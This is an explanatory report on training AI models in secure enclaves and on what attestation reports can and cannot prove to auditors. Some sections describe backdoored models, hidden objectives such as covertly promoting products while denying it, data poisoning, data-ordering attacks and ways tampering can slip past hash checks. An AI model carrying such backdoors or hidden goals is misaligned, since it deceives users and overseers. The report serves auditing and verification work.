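# Training AI inside secure enclaves: what auditors cannot see and what can be proved

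## Enclaves, clean rooms and who can see a training run

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot look into. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave keeps in memory and stops every other program on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, and the field confidential computing. Enclaves existed only on ordinary processors until 2023, when NVIDIA brought them to the GPU, the kind of chip on which most companies train AI models. A developer can now train a model on rented machines whose owner cannot read what the enclave keeps in memory.

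Training a model means running a program that adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs fit a body of data. The data, program and weights are often trade secrets, but anyone checking whether the model has learned something it should not have would want to see them. An enclave makes this check harder by removing readable copies from places where an outsider might have found them. It can also make the check easier by producing signed statements about what ran, which an outsider can verify without taking the developer's word.

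### How an enclave works

Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing networks. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that this protection ends when the data is used. An ordinary machine has to hold data in memory as plain text to compute on it. The host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with administrator rights can read it there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an enclave protects data during use. A memory encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it.

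*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) divides enclaves on ordinary processors into two classes. Intel's SGX, the earlier and smaller kind, isolates a process, meaning one running program, from the operating system around it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system and everything installed on it. This is usually called a confidential virtual machine. The larger unit suits training software, which consists of many libraries, data loaders and drivers that a developer would otherwise have to rework to fit inside one process, but anyone relying on the enclave has far more software to trust.

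Processors alone are also too slow for serious training. Vaswani and colleagues built enclave support into an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, and it ran standard training jobs up to 17 times as fast as enclaves on AMD processors. NVIDIA combined processors with GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they divide the work. A confidential virtual machine on the processor handles the network, loads the GPU's driver and sends the GPU its commands, while one or more GPUs, each its own enclave, do the arithmetic. The design treats only the inside of the chip packages as trusted. An attacker may control the host's operating system and probe the wires on the board, so anything sent between packages must be encrypted.

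How much NVIDIA's system encrypts depends on the GPU generation. Verma and Drean (2026), who work for the enclave vendor Tinfoil, describe the coverage in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The system encrypts the CPU's memory, the PCIe link between CPU and GPU and, from the Blackwell generation on, the NVLink connections between GPUs. Data in the GPU's cores and in its own memory, which sits inside the package, is unencrypted. On the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), NVLink traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted, and NVIDIA only isolates the group of GPUs from outside access. Somebody with physical access and the right equipment could therefore read more on Hopper.

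Remote attestation lets a customer check that a host is using an enclave, rather than take the host's word for it. Bursell, who heads the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, explains the steps in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. The chip first computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and data in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The chip signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, and the signed statement is called an attestation report. A verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of the expected software. If both checks succeed, and nobody has broken the hardware, the verifier knows which program is running without having seen the data it runs on.

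A data clean room lets parties compute on pooled data without showing one another their records. Two hospitals, for example, might use one to train a diagnostic model on data from both sets of patients. Some clean rooms require the parties to trust the operator not to read the records, while others run in an enclave that prevents the operator from reading them. Phala, the vendor behind *Private Training*, advertises an enclave-based clean room that allows queries without access to the raw records and releases only approved, aggregate results.

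### What a checker would be looking for

Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what the model learns. For example, a seller poisons a shopping assistant by posting many fake positive reviews on a site, knowing that the assistant's developer will collect the site's pages as training data.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code but leave out the password check whenever a certain company's name appears in the file. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues across many settings, without a trigger, and does not disclose when asked. For example, a model might nudge people towards its maker's products in both travel plans and medical advice, and deny having any preference.

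Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, note that some researchers use "backdoor attack" and "data poisoning" interchangeably. Poisoning is a way to tamper with a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. A developer's own engineer could install the same backdoor through the training code and leave the data clean, so an auditor who read every training example would find nothing. A hidden objective could also arise by accident, from a badly chosen reward during training. Mo and colleagues warn that a small malicious change to the data or the training process can do large damage that is difficult or even impossible to detect. Auditors may therefore need access to the training run as well as the finished model.

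### Who sees the data, the code and the weights

Engineers who design these systems start by listing the parties who distrust one another. Mo and colleagues name the data owners, the host, the model owners and whoever receives the results. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which concerns finished models, lists a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. Neither list includes an auditor or a regulator, so the table adds both. It assumes a developer who rents machines from a cloud host, an enclave that works as designed, and a clean room that runs inside an enclave.

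| Party | Ordinary cloud training | Training in an enclave | Training in a clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, code and weights | Data, code and weights, unless it has locked itself out | Its own code and usually the weights, but not other parties' records |
| Data owners | Their own data | Their own data, and a hash of the code to check before they release it | Their own data; the code if they must approve it; the weights if the agreement grants them |
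| Cloud host | Able to read data, code and weights in memory | None of them | None of them |
| Outside auditor | What the developer provides | What the developer provides, which may include an attestation report | What the parties agree to provide, which may include an attestation report |
| Regulator | What the law can obtain from the developer or from the host | What the law can obtain from the developer; the host has only encrypted copies | What the law can obtain from each party separately |

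Enclaves take little away from outside auditors, who rarely saw training data before and rarely see it now. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that anyone can query a model through its public interface, while developers heavily restrict access to its written reasoning, internal activations and weights. A few trusted organisations, such as the evaluator METR and the British and American government institutes, sometimes get varying degrees of further access. Both writers come from Tinfoil, which sells a remedy for this problem, but their description is hard to dispute. An auditor who cannot get the weights was unlikely to get the training data, even without an enclave.

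The loss appears in the host's row, where "able to read" changes to "none". Lee and colleagues describe how easily a curious or compromised cloud provider can inspect or copy a customer's training data and weights. Security engineers treat that access as a threat to remove, but it also makes the provider a second source of evidence for investigators, with no stake in whether the model turns out to be clean.

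Confidential computing narrows what auditors can learn from host logs. The host of a confidential virtual machine can no longer take a readable snapshot of memory, or use one to identify the program the customer was running. It still knows who rented the GPUs, how many, for how long and how much encrypted traffic went in and out. A large job also still shows up in power readings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written for the vendor Confidential.ai, reports that confidential mode did not raise power draw and sometimes lowered it slightly.

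Memory encryption also limits physical inspection. An inspector who copies a server's memory at the data centre, even with a warrant, gets ciphertext and then has to go to whoever holds the keys. Even someone working inside the virtual machine has fewer tools than usual, because NVIDIA disables GPU kernel profiling and fine-grained timers in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA does this to keep protected memory from leaking through them.

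Training inside an enclave also reduces the number of insiders who might come across something in a run and report it. The host's technicians can no longer do so, which leaves the developer's engineers, who wrote the code and loaded the data.

There seems to be no public case of a regulator reading a training run off a cloud host's machines, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has no independent host. So far, then, enclaves have closed off a possible way to get evidence rather than one regulators are known to use. Losing it would matter most when the developer is itself the suspect, because nearly every remaining way to get readable evidence goes through the developer.

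The hardware keeps out the host and anyone whose powers are no greater than the host's. It doesn't stop a developer from giving an auditor the dataset, the logs or a copy of the weights, because the developer ordinarily supplied the data and holds the keys. If a developer trains in an enclave and the auditor gets nothing, the developer has withheld it, as it could have done on an unprotected machine. The risk is that the enclave gives the developer a more respectable excuse, since "the data is sealed" sounds like a technical fact even when the developer has chosen not to share the data.

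Sometimes the barrier to inspection really is technical. Phala's training product gives each data owner a separate key and puts the job behind a gate that needs several signatures. Under this design, even a willing developer may be unable to produce the pooled records. An auditor would have to persuade every owner, or have secured testing rights before the job began. Because the barrier results from a design choice, a regulator or customer who cares about later inspection has to raise it at the design stage.

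Enclaves benefit data owners, who must otherwise hand over their records to an ordinary cloud and trust the operator not to misuse them. With an enclave, as Vaswani and colleagues describe, they can check the attestation first and release the decryption key only to the program they agreed to.

### How much training happens in enclaves

Most known use of GPU enclaves is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Apple, which uses them for server-side inference, and the speech company Deepgram, which keeps its model weights and customers' audio encrypted while the model runs. Dell and SpaceXAI use the same technology to protect weights on customers' premises. The Cohere product that Kerner reports on, launched in September 2026, is also an inference service.

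Some companies offer smaller-scale training inside enclaves. *Confidential Neural Computing* (Woodworth and Yao, 2024), from Google, presents a framework for training and running generative models in enclaves. Tinfoil (2026) describes itself as the first provider of enclaves that span several GPUs, and it supports both Hopper and Blackwell. Its customer Workshop Labs is using these enclaves to build a service in which clients fine-tune open models (train them further, usually on far less data than the original training used) on sensitive data. Phala offers fine-tuning for one customer and joint training across several, on Intel processors with H100 or H200 GPUs, and promises a signed manifest that ties together the code, the datasets and the model. These are vendors' accounts of their own products. None of this work amounts to training a frontier model from scratch, the case that matters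 most to a regulator worried about what the largest models have learned.

Speed used to be an obvious reason for that. Early in 2025, Lee and colleagues estimated how much slower confidential training would be on several GPUs, and the slowdown looked prohibitive. In the common method they studied, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and the GPUs then combine their results by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at each step a GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. A training step with *k* exchanges therefore needs 4*k*(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU. On four GPUs, that is 60 operations for the small image model ResNet-50 and 1,704 for the language model GPT-2 XL, which needs 142 exchanges. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long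 for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to about 3.

Those numbers came from an emulation. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs as a stand-in. They checked it against a single real H100. Measurements on real multi-GPU systems arrived in June 2026 and show much smaller slowdowns. The B200 rows below come from Asad and Grunseid, with step times converted into lost throughput, and the H200 and B300 rows come from Verma and Drean.

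| Machine | Training job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit arithmetic | about 12% |
| 8 × B200 | the same model, 8-bit arithmetic | about 19% |
| 8 × B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | about 10% |
| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 18.0% |
| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 32.3% |
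| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 21.0% |
| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 29.7% |

Both companies sell enclaves and would presumably like these numbers to be low, which makes Verma and Drean's 30% more believable, if anything. They used one run per setting, so the decimals mean little. The pattern makes sense, though, because LoRA trains only a small set of extra weights, so each step has less arithmetic to spread the fixed overhead over. A 10% loss would add about $110 million to a training run that costs a billion dollars in machine time. That is a lot of money, but a government could impose such a cost or a security-minded developer could accept it.

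Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic itself. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 0.998 of normal speed. The delay comes from communication, and the two vendors disagree about its cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to the encryption of traffic between GPUs and say the hardware makes it unavoidable. Verma and Drean's measurements make that doubtful. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic, yet confidential mode still adds 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, a software update might remove some of the slowdown.

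Inference loses less performance when the software suits the enclave. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 1 to 3%, and NVIDIA reports 1 to 7.5% for a large model on B300 machines. Research prototypes suggest that training could approach these figures. Vaswani and colleagues measured under 5% on their Graphcore board, though the prototype left the links between chips unencrypted. *SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.3% for a system that combines enclaves with secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that are meaningless on their own.

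Scale is now a bigger obstacle than speed. All the vendor measurements in the table come from a single machine with eight GPUs, while frontier training uses thousands of GPUs across many machines. Normally a GPU sends data straight to the network card. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data going to a GPU on another machine has to pass through both machines' processors, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. They did not measure the effect on training. Lee and colleagues expected the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck. A newer standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly, but the hardware and driver support had not shipped for Asad and Grunseid's system by June 2026.

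NVIDIA is making the protected unit larger. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA lists the rack as available, and Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave began offering it by October 2026. Later that month NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a customer a whole dedicated server on somebody else's premises. Sina's Chinese-language report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes the intended buyers as frontier developers with sensitive workloads on third-party clouds. Until now, an outside host could have read these developers' training runs.

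## What an attestation of a training run proves

An attestation report can show an auditor that a known program, running on genuine hardware, took in certain data and produced certain weights. It can do this without revealing the data or the weights. It can't show that the data was clean or that the program was a good one to run. Much of an auditor's work is therefore finding out whose hashes to compare the report with and what those people checked.

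### One report from start to finish

Suppose a developer rents a server with Intel TDX processors and an NVIDIA H100, trains a model on it, and wants to convince an auditor that the run went as described.

The host creates a trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine, and chooses what software to load into it. The auditor doesn't need to trust that choice, because the TDX module, Intel's software for managing trust domains, hashes the initial contents. *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, defines this launch measurement as a 48-byte value. If the host adds a backdoor to the image, the value changes. Software loaded later, such as a container holding the training code, is recorded in separate run-time registers. Phala gives the new value of a register after each update as SHA384(old value ‖ SHA384(event)), where ‖ joins two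 strings. Each value depends on the one before it, so nobody can drop an earlier entry without changing the final value.

At this stage the auditor is trusting Intel. In its white paper on TDX, Intel classes the processor, the TDX module, its own signed code modules and a component called the quoting enclave as trusted, and the host's operating system, BIOS and administrator as untrusted.

The training program then runs and, when it finishes, writes its results into a field called report data. These might be a hash of the dataset and a hash of the new weights. The hardware signs whatever the program puts there, without checking that a value labelled "dataset" came from the dataset. The auditor has to trust the program on this point, and can do so only because the earlier measurements identify which program ran. Phala's documentation gives the field's size as 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256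 hashes. A program with more to report can put a hash of the whole list in the field and send the list alongside.

The processor then computes a message authentication code over the measurements and the report data. This code is a tag that nobody can make without a secret key held in the chip. The untrusted host passes the tagged report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave on the same machine. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes, the quoting enclave verifies that the report came from this machine and signs it with a private key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The signed version, which Intel calls a quote, is the attestation report that the auditor receives. The auditor has to trust that Intel certifies only genuine processors and that nobody has extracted a signing key from one, because an attacker with that key could forge reports.

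The quote covers the processor side, but the GPU did most of the arithmetic and needs its own evidence. Intel (2026) explains that a GPU alone is not a complete enclave, because it depends on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in it. The GPU's driver collects signed evidence about the GPU's state. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, NVIDIA's attestation service then fetches the reference values, checks the signatures, compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values and returns a signed token. The token records, among other things, that debugging is off, that secure boot is on, and which versions of the driver and the startup firmware are running. It contains nothing about the training job, so the program in the trust domain has to connect the token to the job by using only the GPU it has checked and including the token in its own evidence.

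NVIDIA makes the chip and runs the service that compares measurements with the reference values. It also generates those values while building the driver and firmware and keeps them in its own repository, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service. NVIDIA runs the comparison service inside an attested enclave, which helps against a dishonest cloud host but leaves the auditor just as dependent on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can do the comparison itself instead of calling NVIDIA's service, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a test of whether the certificate status is recent, so that nobody can pass off an old "good" answer after NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

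Freshness also matters for the whole report, because a developer could otherwise replay an honest report from an earlier run. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends as a challenge and expects to find in the signed reply. GPU evidence can be checked the same way, and its token records whether the nonce matched. This is hard to do for training because an auditor may arrive months after the run ended, too late to send a challenge. A timestamp can replace the nonce, but if the developer starts the job, the developer also supplies the timestamp. An auditor who cares about the date would want an outsider to supply an unpredictable value when the run begins.

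Finally, the auditor checks the signature, the security level of Intel's components, the measurements and the report data, as Intel's guide suggests. Intel supplies signed files for the first two checks, including lists of revoked certificates, and these files currently expire 30 days after download. Unlike a customer checking a live server, an auditor may be checking a training run that has already ended. A processor that was fully patched in March may turn out in June to have had a serious hole all along, so it seems sensible for an auditor to keep the files from the time of the run and also look at the latest ones.

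Attestation evidence depends on the enclave's implementation, up-to-date reference values and trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). That paper is about AI that scores grant applications, but the same dependencies apply to training. Training evidence also depends on a reference hash for the training program, which someone other than Intel or NVIDIA has to supply because they can vouch only for their own components.

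### From a program's hash to a claim about training

An ordinary attestation establishes which program is running. An auditor usually wants to know about a relation, for example whether a model's weights came from a given dataset by a given training procedure. Attesting such a relation is called property attestation.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is the first general software framework for attesting machine learning with enclaves. It puts a small Python script, called a measurer, inside an Intel SGX enclave together with the training code. The script hashes the inputs as the program reads them, hashes the resulting model after training, and has the hardware sign the hashes together. In a "proof of training", the signed statement ties the hash of the model to the hashes of its architecture, training data and training configuration. Other measurers tie a model to its accuracy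 on a test set, or an output to the model that produced it.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, and about 0.01% or less for the larger datasets. But the models were small, with at most 14.7 million parameters, and training was slow because SGX runs only on the CPU. A text classifier with 2 million parameters took 3,564 minutes to train, or nearly two and a half days, so nobody could train a modern language model this way.

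PAL\*M, which appeared in January 2026 from an overlapping group of researchers, moves the idea to larger models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use a TDX trust domain with an H100 and define attestations for ten operations, including training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat. Their definition of training has four inputs: the model architecture M_ar, the training data D_tr, the training configuration T, and the tokenizer M_tok, which is the component that cuts text into the units the model reads. The output is the trained model M_tr. The property is

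M_tr = Train(D_tr, T, M_ar, M_tok)

and the evidence for it consists of

h(M_ar), h_D(D_tr), h(T), h(M_tok), h(M_tr) and the GPU token.

Here h is an ordinary hash function and h_D is whichever hashing method suits the dataset. The program joins these hashes, the operation's name and the challenge, and passes the result to the hardware as report data. The trust domain's measurement identifies the code that ran "Train".

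*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform, rather than a chip, sign the record. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs without using an enclave. To keep users from forging records, it allows only fixed workflows, so far limited to simple classification and regression tasks. An auditor then trusts the platform's operator instead of Intel and NVIDIA. That could work if the operator is independent, such as a public agency, but it doesn't help much when the developer owns the platform.

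### Hashing data that stays on disk

Laminator's method of hashing a dataset fails when the data doesn't fit in protected memory. Training software commonly leaves a large dataset on disk and reads records as it needs them. The host controls the disk, and the auditor doesn't trust the host. If the program hashed the whole file at the start, the host could swap in different records afterwards. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it.

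Training software also normally reads records in shuffled order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M gets round this with a multiset hash, a fixed-size fingerprint of a collection that doesn't depend on the order of its members. (A multiset is a set in which a member can occur more than once.) The formula is

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

where the product runs over every distinct member b, and M_b is the number of times b occurs. The function h turns each member into a large, random-looking number, and the multiplication wraps around at a large prime. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits. The program needs to keep only the running product, and it multiplies in one new number per record.

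Take a toy version that uses the prime 101, and suppose three records hash to 17, 5 and 40. Their product is 3,400, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 101. Reading the records in any other order also gives 67. If the host changes the second record so that it hashes to 8, the result becomes 87. Anyone could find a different set of records that also gives 67, because the prime is so small. Finding one should be infeasible with a 2,048-bit prime, since it would require solving a version of the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty much of today's cryptography also relies on.

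This would let the host reorder the records. It could return record 2 when the program requests record 1, and record 1 when the program requests record 2, without changing the collection or the product. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record joined to the index the program requested. If the host swaps the first two records, the program hashes "record 2, index 1" and "record 1, index 2", neither of which belongs to the expected collection.

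The index stops the host from substituting one record for another, but it doesn't fix the order of the program's requests. The product is the same whether the program requests indices 1, 2, 3 or 3, 1, 2. The paper's security theorem lets the adversary choose the order and guarantees only that each index came with the right record.

The order of the training data can greatly affect the resulting model. Language models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of records, so early and late batches can have different effects. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) tests attacks that change only the order of the data. In one of the worst reported cases, test accuracy fell by 80 percentage points, to about 11%. In some other settings, it fell by less than 2 points.

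The measured code and configuration must determine the order of the training data. The simplest way to ensure this is to put the shuffling routine in the measured image and its random seed in the configuration, since the attestation report contains hashes of both. A developer could still try many seeds beforehand and keep the one whose model it likes best. An auditor could prevent that by requiring the program to derive the seed from the auditor's challenge. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related design that keeps the random numbers, the optimizer and the model's state inside a processor enclave. Ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, and the enclave recomputes a random sample of their work to catch cheating.

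PAL\*M also requires the program to read every record exactly once. The formula could handle a second pass, since every exponent would become 2 and the auditor would expect the square of the original product. A program that reads only part of a dataset is harder to handle. For that case, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check any single record. The work for each check grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

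An auditor may be unable to connect the dataset in the training report to the one somebody reviewed, for two reasons. The dataset's published hash is probably an ordinary one, which an auditor can't compare with a multiset hash. Training programs also seldom read raw text, because an earlier step has usually cut it into tokens. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, shows how PAL\*M fills these gaps with two further attestations. A proof of binding shows that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash came from the same data, and a proof of preprocessing ties the tokenized dataset to the raw one.

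### What PAL\*M costs and how far its tests went

The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its results tables contain two slightly higher values, both for Llama-3.1-8B. The published percentages also divide the extra time by the total time, including the extra time, which makes large overheads look smaller than they are. The last column below divides the extra time by the time the same job takes in an enclave without PAL\*M, which is the more usual comparison.

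| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Overhead as published | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% | 12.8% |
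| Computing the distribution of an attribute in a text dataset | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% | 73.9% |
| Preprocessing 1% of the same dataset | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60.4% |

In every row that involves a dataset, the data stayed on disk. Hashing one record took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds regardless of the job. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, where each record already takes hundreds of milliseconds to process. For the attribute check, a simple statistical pass over 74 million records, hashing took up about two-thirds of each worker's time. The 74% increase is tolerable because an operator needs to run this check only once per dataset. When the dataset fitted in memory and the program could hash it all at once, the overhead for training fell to 0.014%.

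Hashing would probably remain practical for a very large model. At the GPT-2 run's rate of 2.44 milliseconds per 1,024-token sequence, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about 276 days on one processor core, or under seven hours on a thousand cores. Each machine could hash its own share of the data, and the results could be multiplied together in any order. The training itself is harder to scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a model from 2019, from scratch, and they did so on a single H100. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only with LoRA, a lighter method. For runs across many machines, they leave open how an auditor would verify all the separate reports and what happens if some of the machines are corrupt.

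They also checked the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, the attacker controls the disk, the network and the host. Tamarin confirmed that the signing keys stay secret and that a report passes verification only if the host installed the image named in the report and the quoting enclave signed the report. The proof doesn't cover whether that image is the right one, so the auditor has to compare the measurement with a reference value. The result is good evidence that the message flow has no logical flaw, but weaker evidence about the software, because the model assumes that hash functions and signatures are perfect and that the code in the trust domain is honest. It also treats the trust domain and its GPU as one trusted unit. For data on disk, the program in the model requests records in numerical order,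 so the proof doesn't establish who controls the shuffle in a real run.

PAL\*M does not claim to stop physical attacks, such as wiring a probe to the memory bus or swapping the GPU. It also excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like.

### A small fine-tuning example

In a hypothetical example, a bank fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 customer-service conversations. This is about the size of the fine-tuning job in the table above, where attestation added less than four minutes to a run of more than four hours. A consultant reviewed the conversations last month and recorded an ordinary hash of the file containing them. The bank's regulator now wants evidence that the model was fine-tuned on that file, but the bank doesn't want to share the conversations. The regulator receives a signed report with the entries below, in which the hash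 values are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Value | What the regulator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Trust domain image, including the training program | 7c1e… | The value the program's reviewer computed |
| Base model, h(M) | a90b… | The hash on the publisher's website |
| Tokenizer, h(M_tok) | 35d2… | The same website |
| Configuration, h(T) | e817… | The configuration file, which the bank has disclosed |
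| Type of optimization, h(id_opt) | 04fa… | The program's list of methods, where this entry stands for LoRA |
| Dataset, MSH(D_opt) | b66d… | A proof of binding that links it to the consultant's hash |
| Fine-tuned model, h(M_opt) | 58c3… | Nothing yet, since the model is new |
| GPU token | pass | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Challenge | 19f4… | The number the regulator sent before the run |

Everything matches. The regulator has seen none of the conversations and none of the weights. It can now ask what it has learned.

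The best-supported claim is that the model came from the reviewed file. If the host or the bank had altered a single conversation, the dataset entry would differ. But the entry can't rule out influence from elsewhere. A developer could hide extra training material in the program image, where only someone reading the code would find it. The report also identifies the base model the bank used, but if the publisher had built a backdoor into that model, the fine-tuned model might inherit it even if every hash matched.

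The claim that the reviewed code did the training is a little weaker, because the hardware measures code when it loads, and an attacker may take control of the program afterwards. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point to known vulnerabilities in PyTorch, TensorFlow and the pickle file format. Loading a malicious pickle file can run any code inside it. Such a file could therefore take over the training program and make it write false hashes into the report, while the measurements still matched the reviewed code.

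Their remedy, EVOLVE, routes nearly every memory write through a monitor, along with every jump to a function whose address the program computes at run time. The monitor marks the run as invalid if code outside the requested operation touches the output. EVOLVE works on TDX, but so far only for small models that answer requests on the CPU. With it, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The monitor can't track what a GPU writes to its own memory, so it can't yet protect the training of a language model. Until something like it can, a training program that rejects risky file formats is more useful to an auditor than one that accepts them.

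The report also can't prove that nobody changed the model later. It describes the weights at the moment training ended, and the bank could edit them the next day. But the regulator now has the value 58c3… and can check any copy of the model against it. PAL\*M's attestation of a chat session includes the hash of the model that answered, so a customer could in principle confirm that the reply came from the same weights. Most of the overhead comes from hashing the weights, which took about 27 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. This tripled the time for a single prompt and added about 13% to a session of 50.

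The hashes can also fail to match for honest reasons. Companies often quantize a model before releasing it, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes its hash. The bank would then need another attestation that the quantized model came from the model with hash 58c3…. Even when the weights match, the match doesn't cover the instructions and filters that a company adds to its model, which can change its behavior a good deal.

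The attestation report can't show by itself whether the data was clean. Suppose somebody had written 200 of the 50,000 conversations to teach the model to push the bank's own insurance. The hash of the file would still be b66d…, because those conversations were already there when the consultant recorded the hash. A matching hash shows that the file is the same one, but not that its contents are good. Similarly, Duddu and colleagues write that an attestation can confirm that a program used a certain privacy technique, but not that the program implemented it correctly.

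Knowing which file was used is still useful, because a judgment about the file can then be applied to a model trained on it. If the consultant read the conversations carefully and found them sound, the regulator can apply that finding to model 58c3… without repeating the work. If someone discovers the 200 planted conversations next year, the regulator can identify every attested model that was trained on file b66d…. The bank also can't claim to have used a different file.

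An attestation can also cover the result of a check. Duddu and colleagues note that any test a developer can write in Python can become an attested property, so a program inside the enclave could scan the conversations for insurance advertising and report the count. The regulator would then know that this scan ran on this file and what it found. Whether the scan would catch subtler phrasing depends on who wrote the scan. Auditors can have their own tests run in the same way.

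That leaves the objective, meaning what the training rewarded. The configuration usually names it, and since the bank disclosed the file behind e817…, the regulator can read it. But a reward that looks reasonable, such as one for customer satisfaction, may teach a model to flatter customers or hide bad news. Many companies also train with a reward model, a second neural network that scores the model's answers, or on text that the model writes during training. PAL\*M's definitions of training and fine-tuning have no entry for either. A developer could add entries, and the report would then identify the reward model by its hash. The auditor would still have to check whether that reward model favors the right things.

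### Reviewed source, reproducible builds and logs

The first row of the bank's table compares the training program with "the value the program's reviewer computed". The source of that value matters because, if the bank had supplied it, the match would show only that the bank ran the program it said it ran, whatever that program does. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is linked to something real, such as an audit. The group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, gives the example of a government that forces a cloud company to install compromised software. The compromised version has a valid hash, and a customer who compares it with the company's own list will see a match.

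Machine code is very hard to read, so a reviewer has to start from the source code, but the chip measures the machine code that runs in the enclave. Compilers often add timestamps, file paths and other incidental details, so two people who build the same source code may get different files with different hashes. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences and fix the version of every tool and library, so that anyone who builds the source gets the same file, bit for bit. The reviewer can then read the source, build it, compute the launch measurement on an ordinary computer and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Without a reproducible build, the reviewer must take the developer's word that the source code and the hash belong together.

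Even then, nobody reads all the code. A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, Python, PyTorch and many smaller libraries. A bank's own training script might be a few hundred lines, which a careful person could read in a day. For the rest, the reviewer can at best confirm that the image contains the same public versions everyone else uses, and hope that others have reviewed them. An outside reviewer can't do even that for the GPU's closed firmware, because only NVIDIA has the source.

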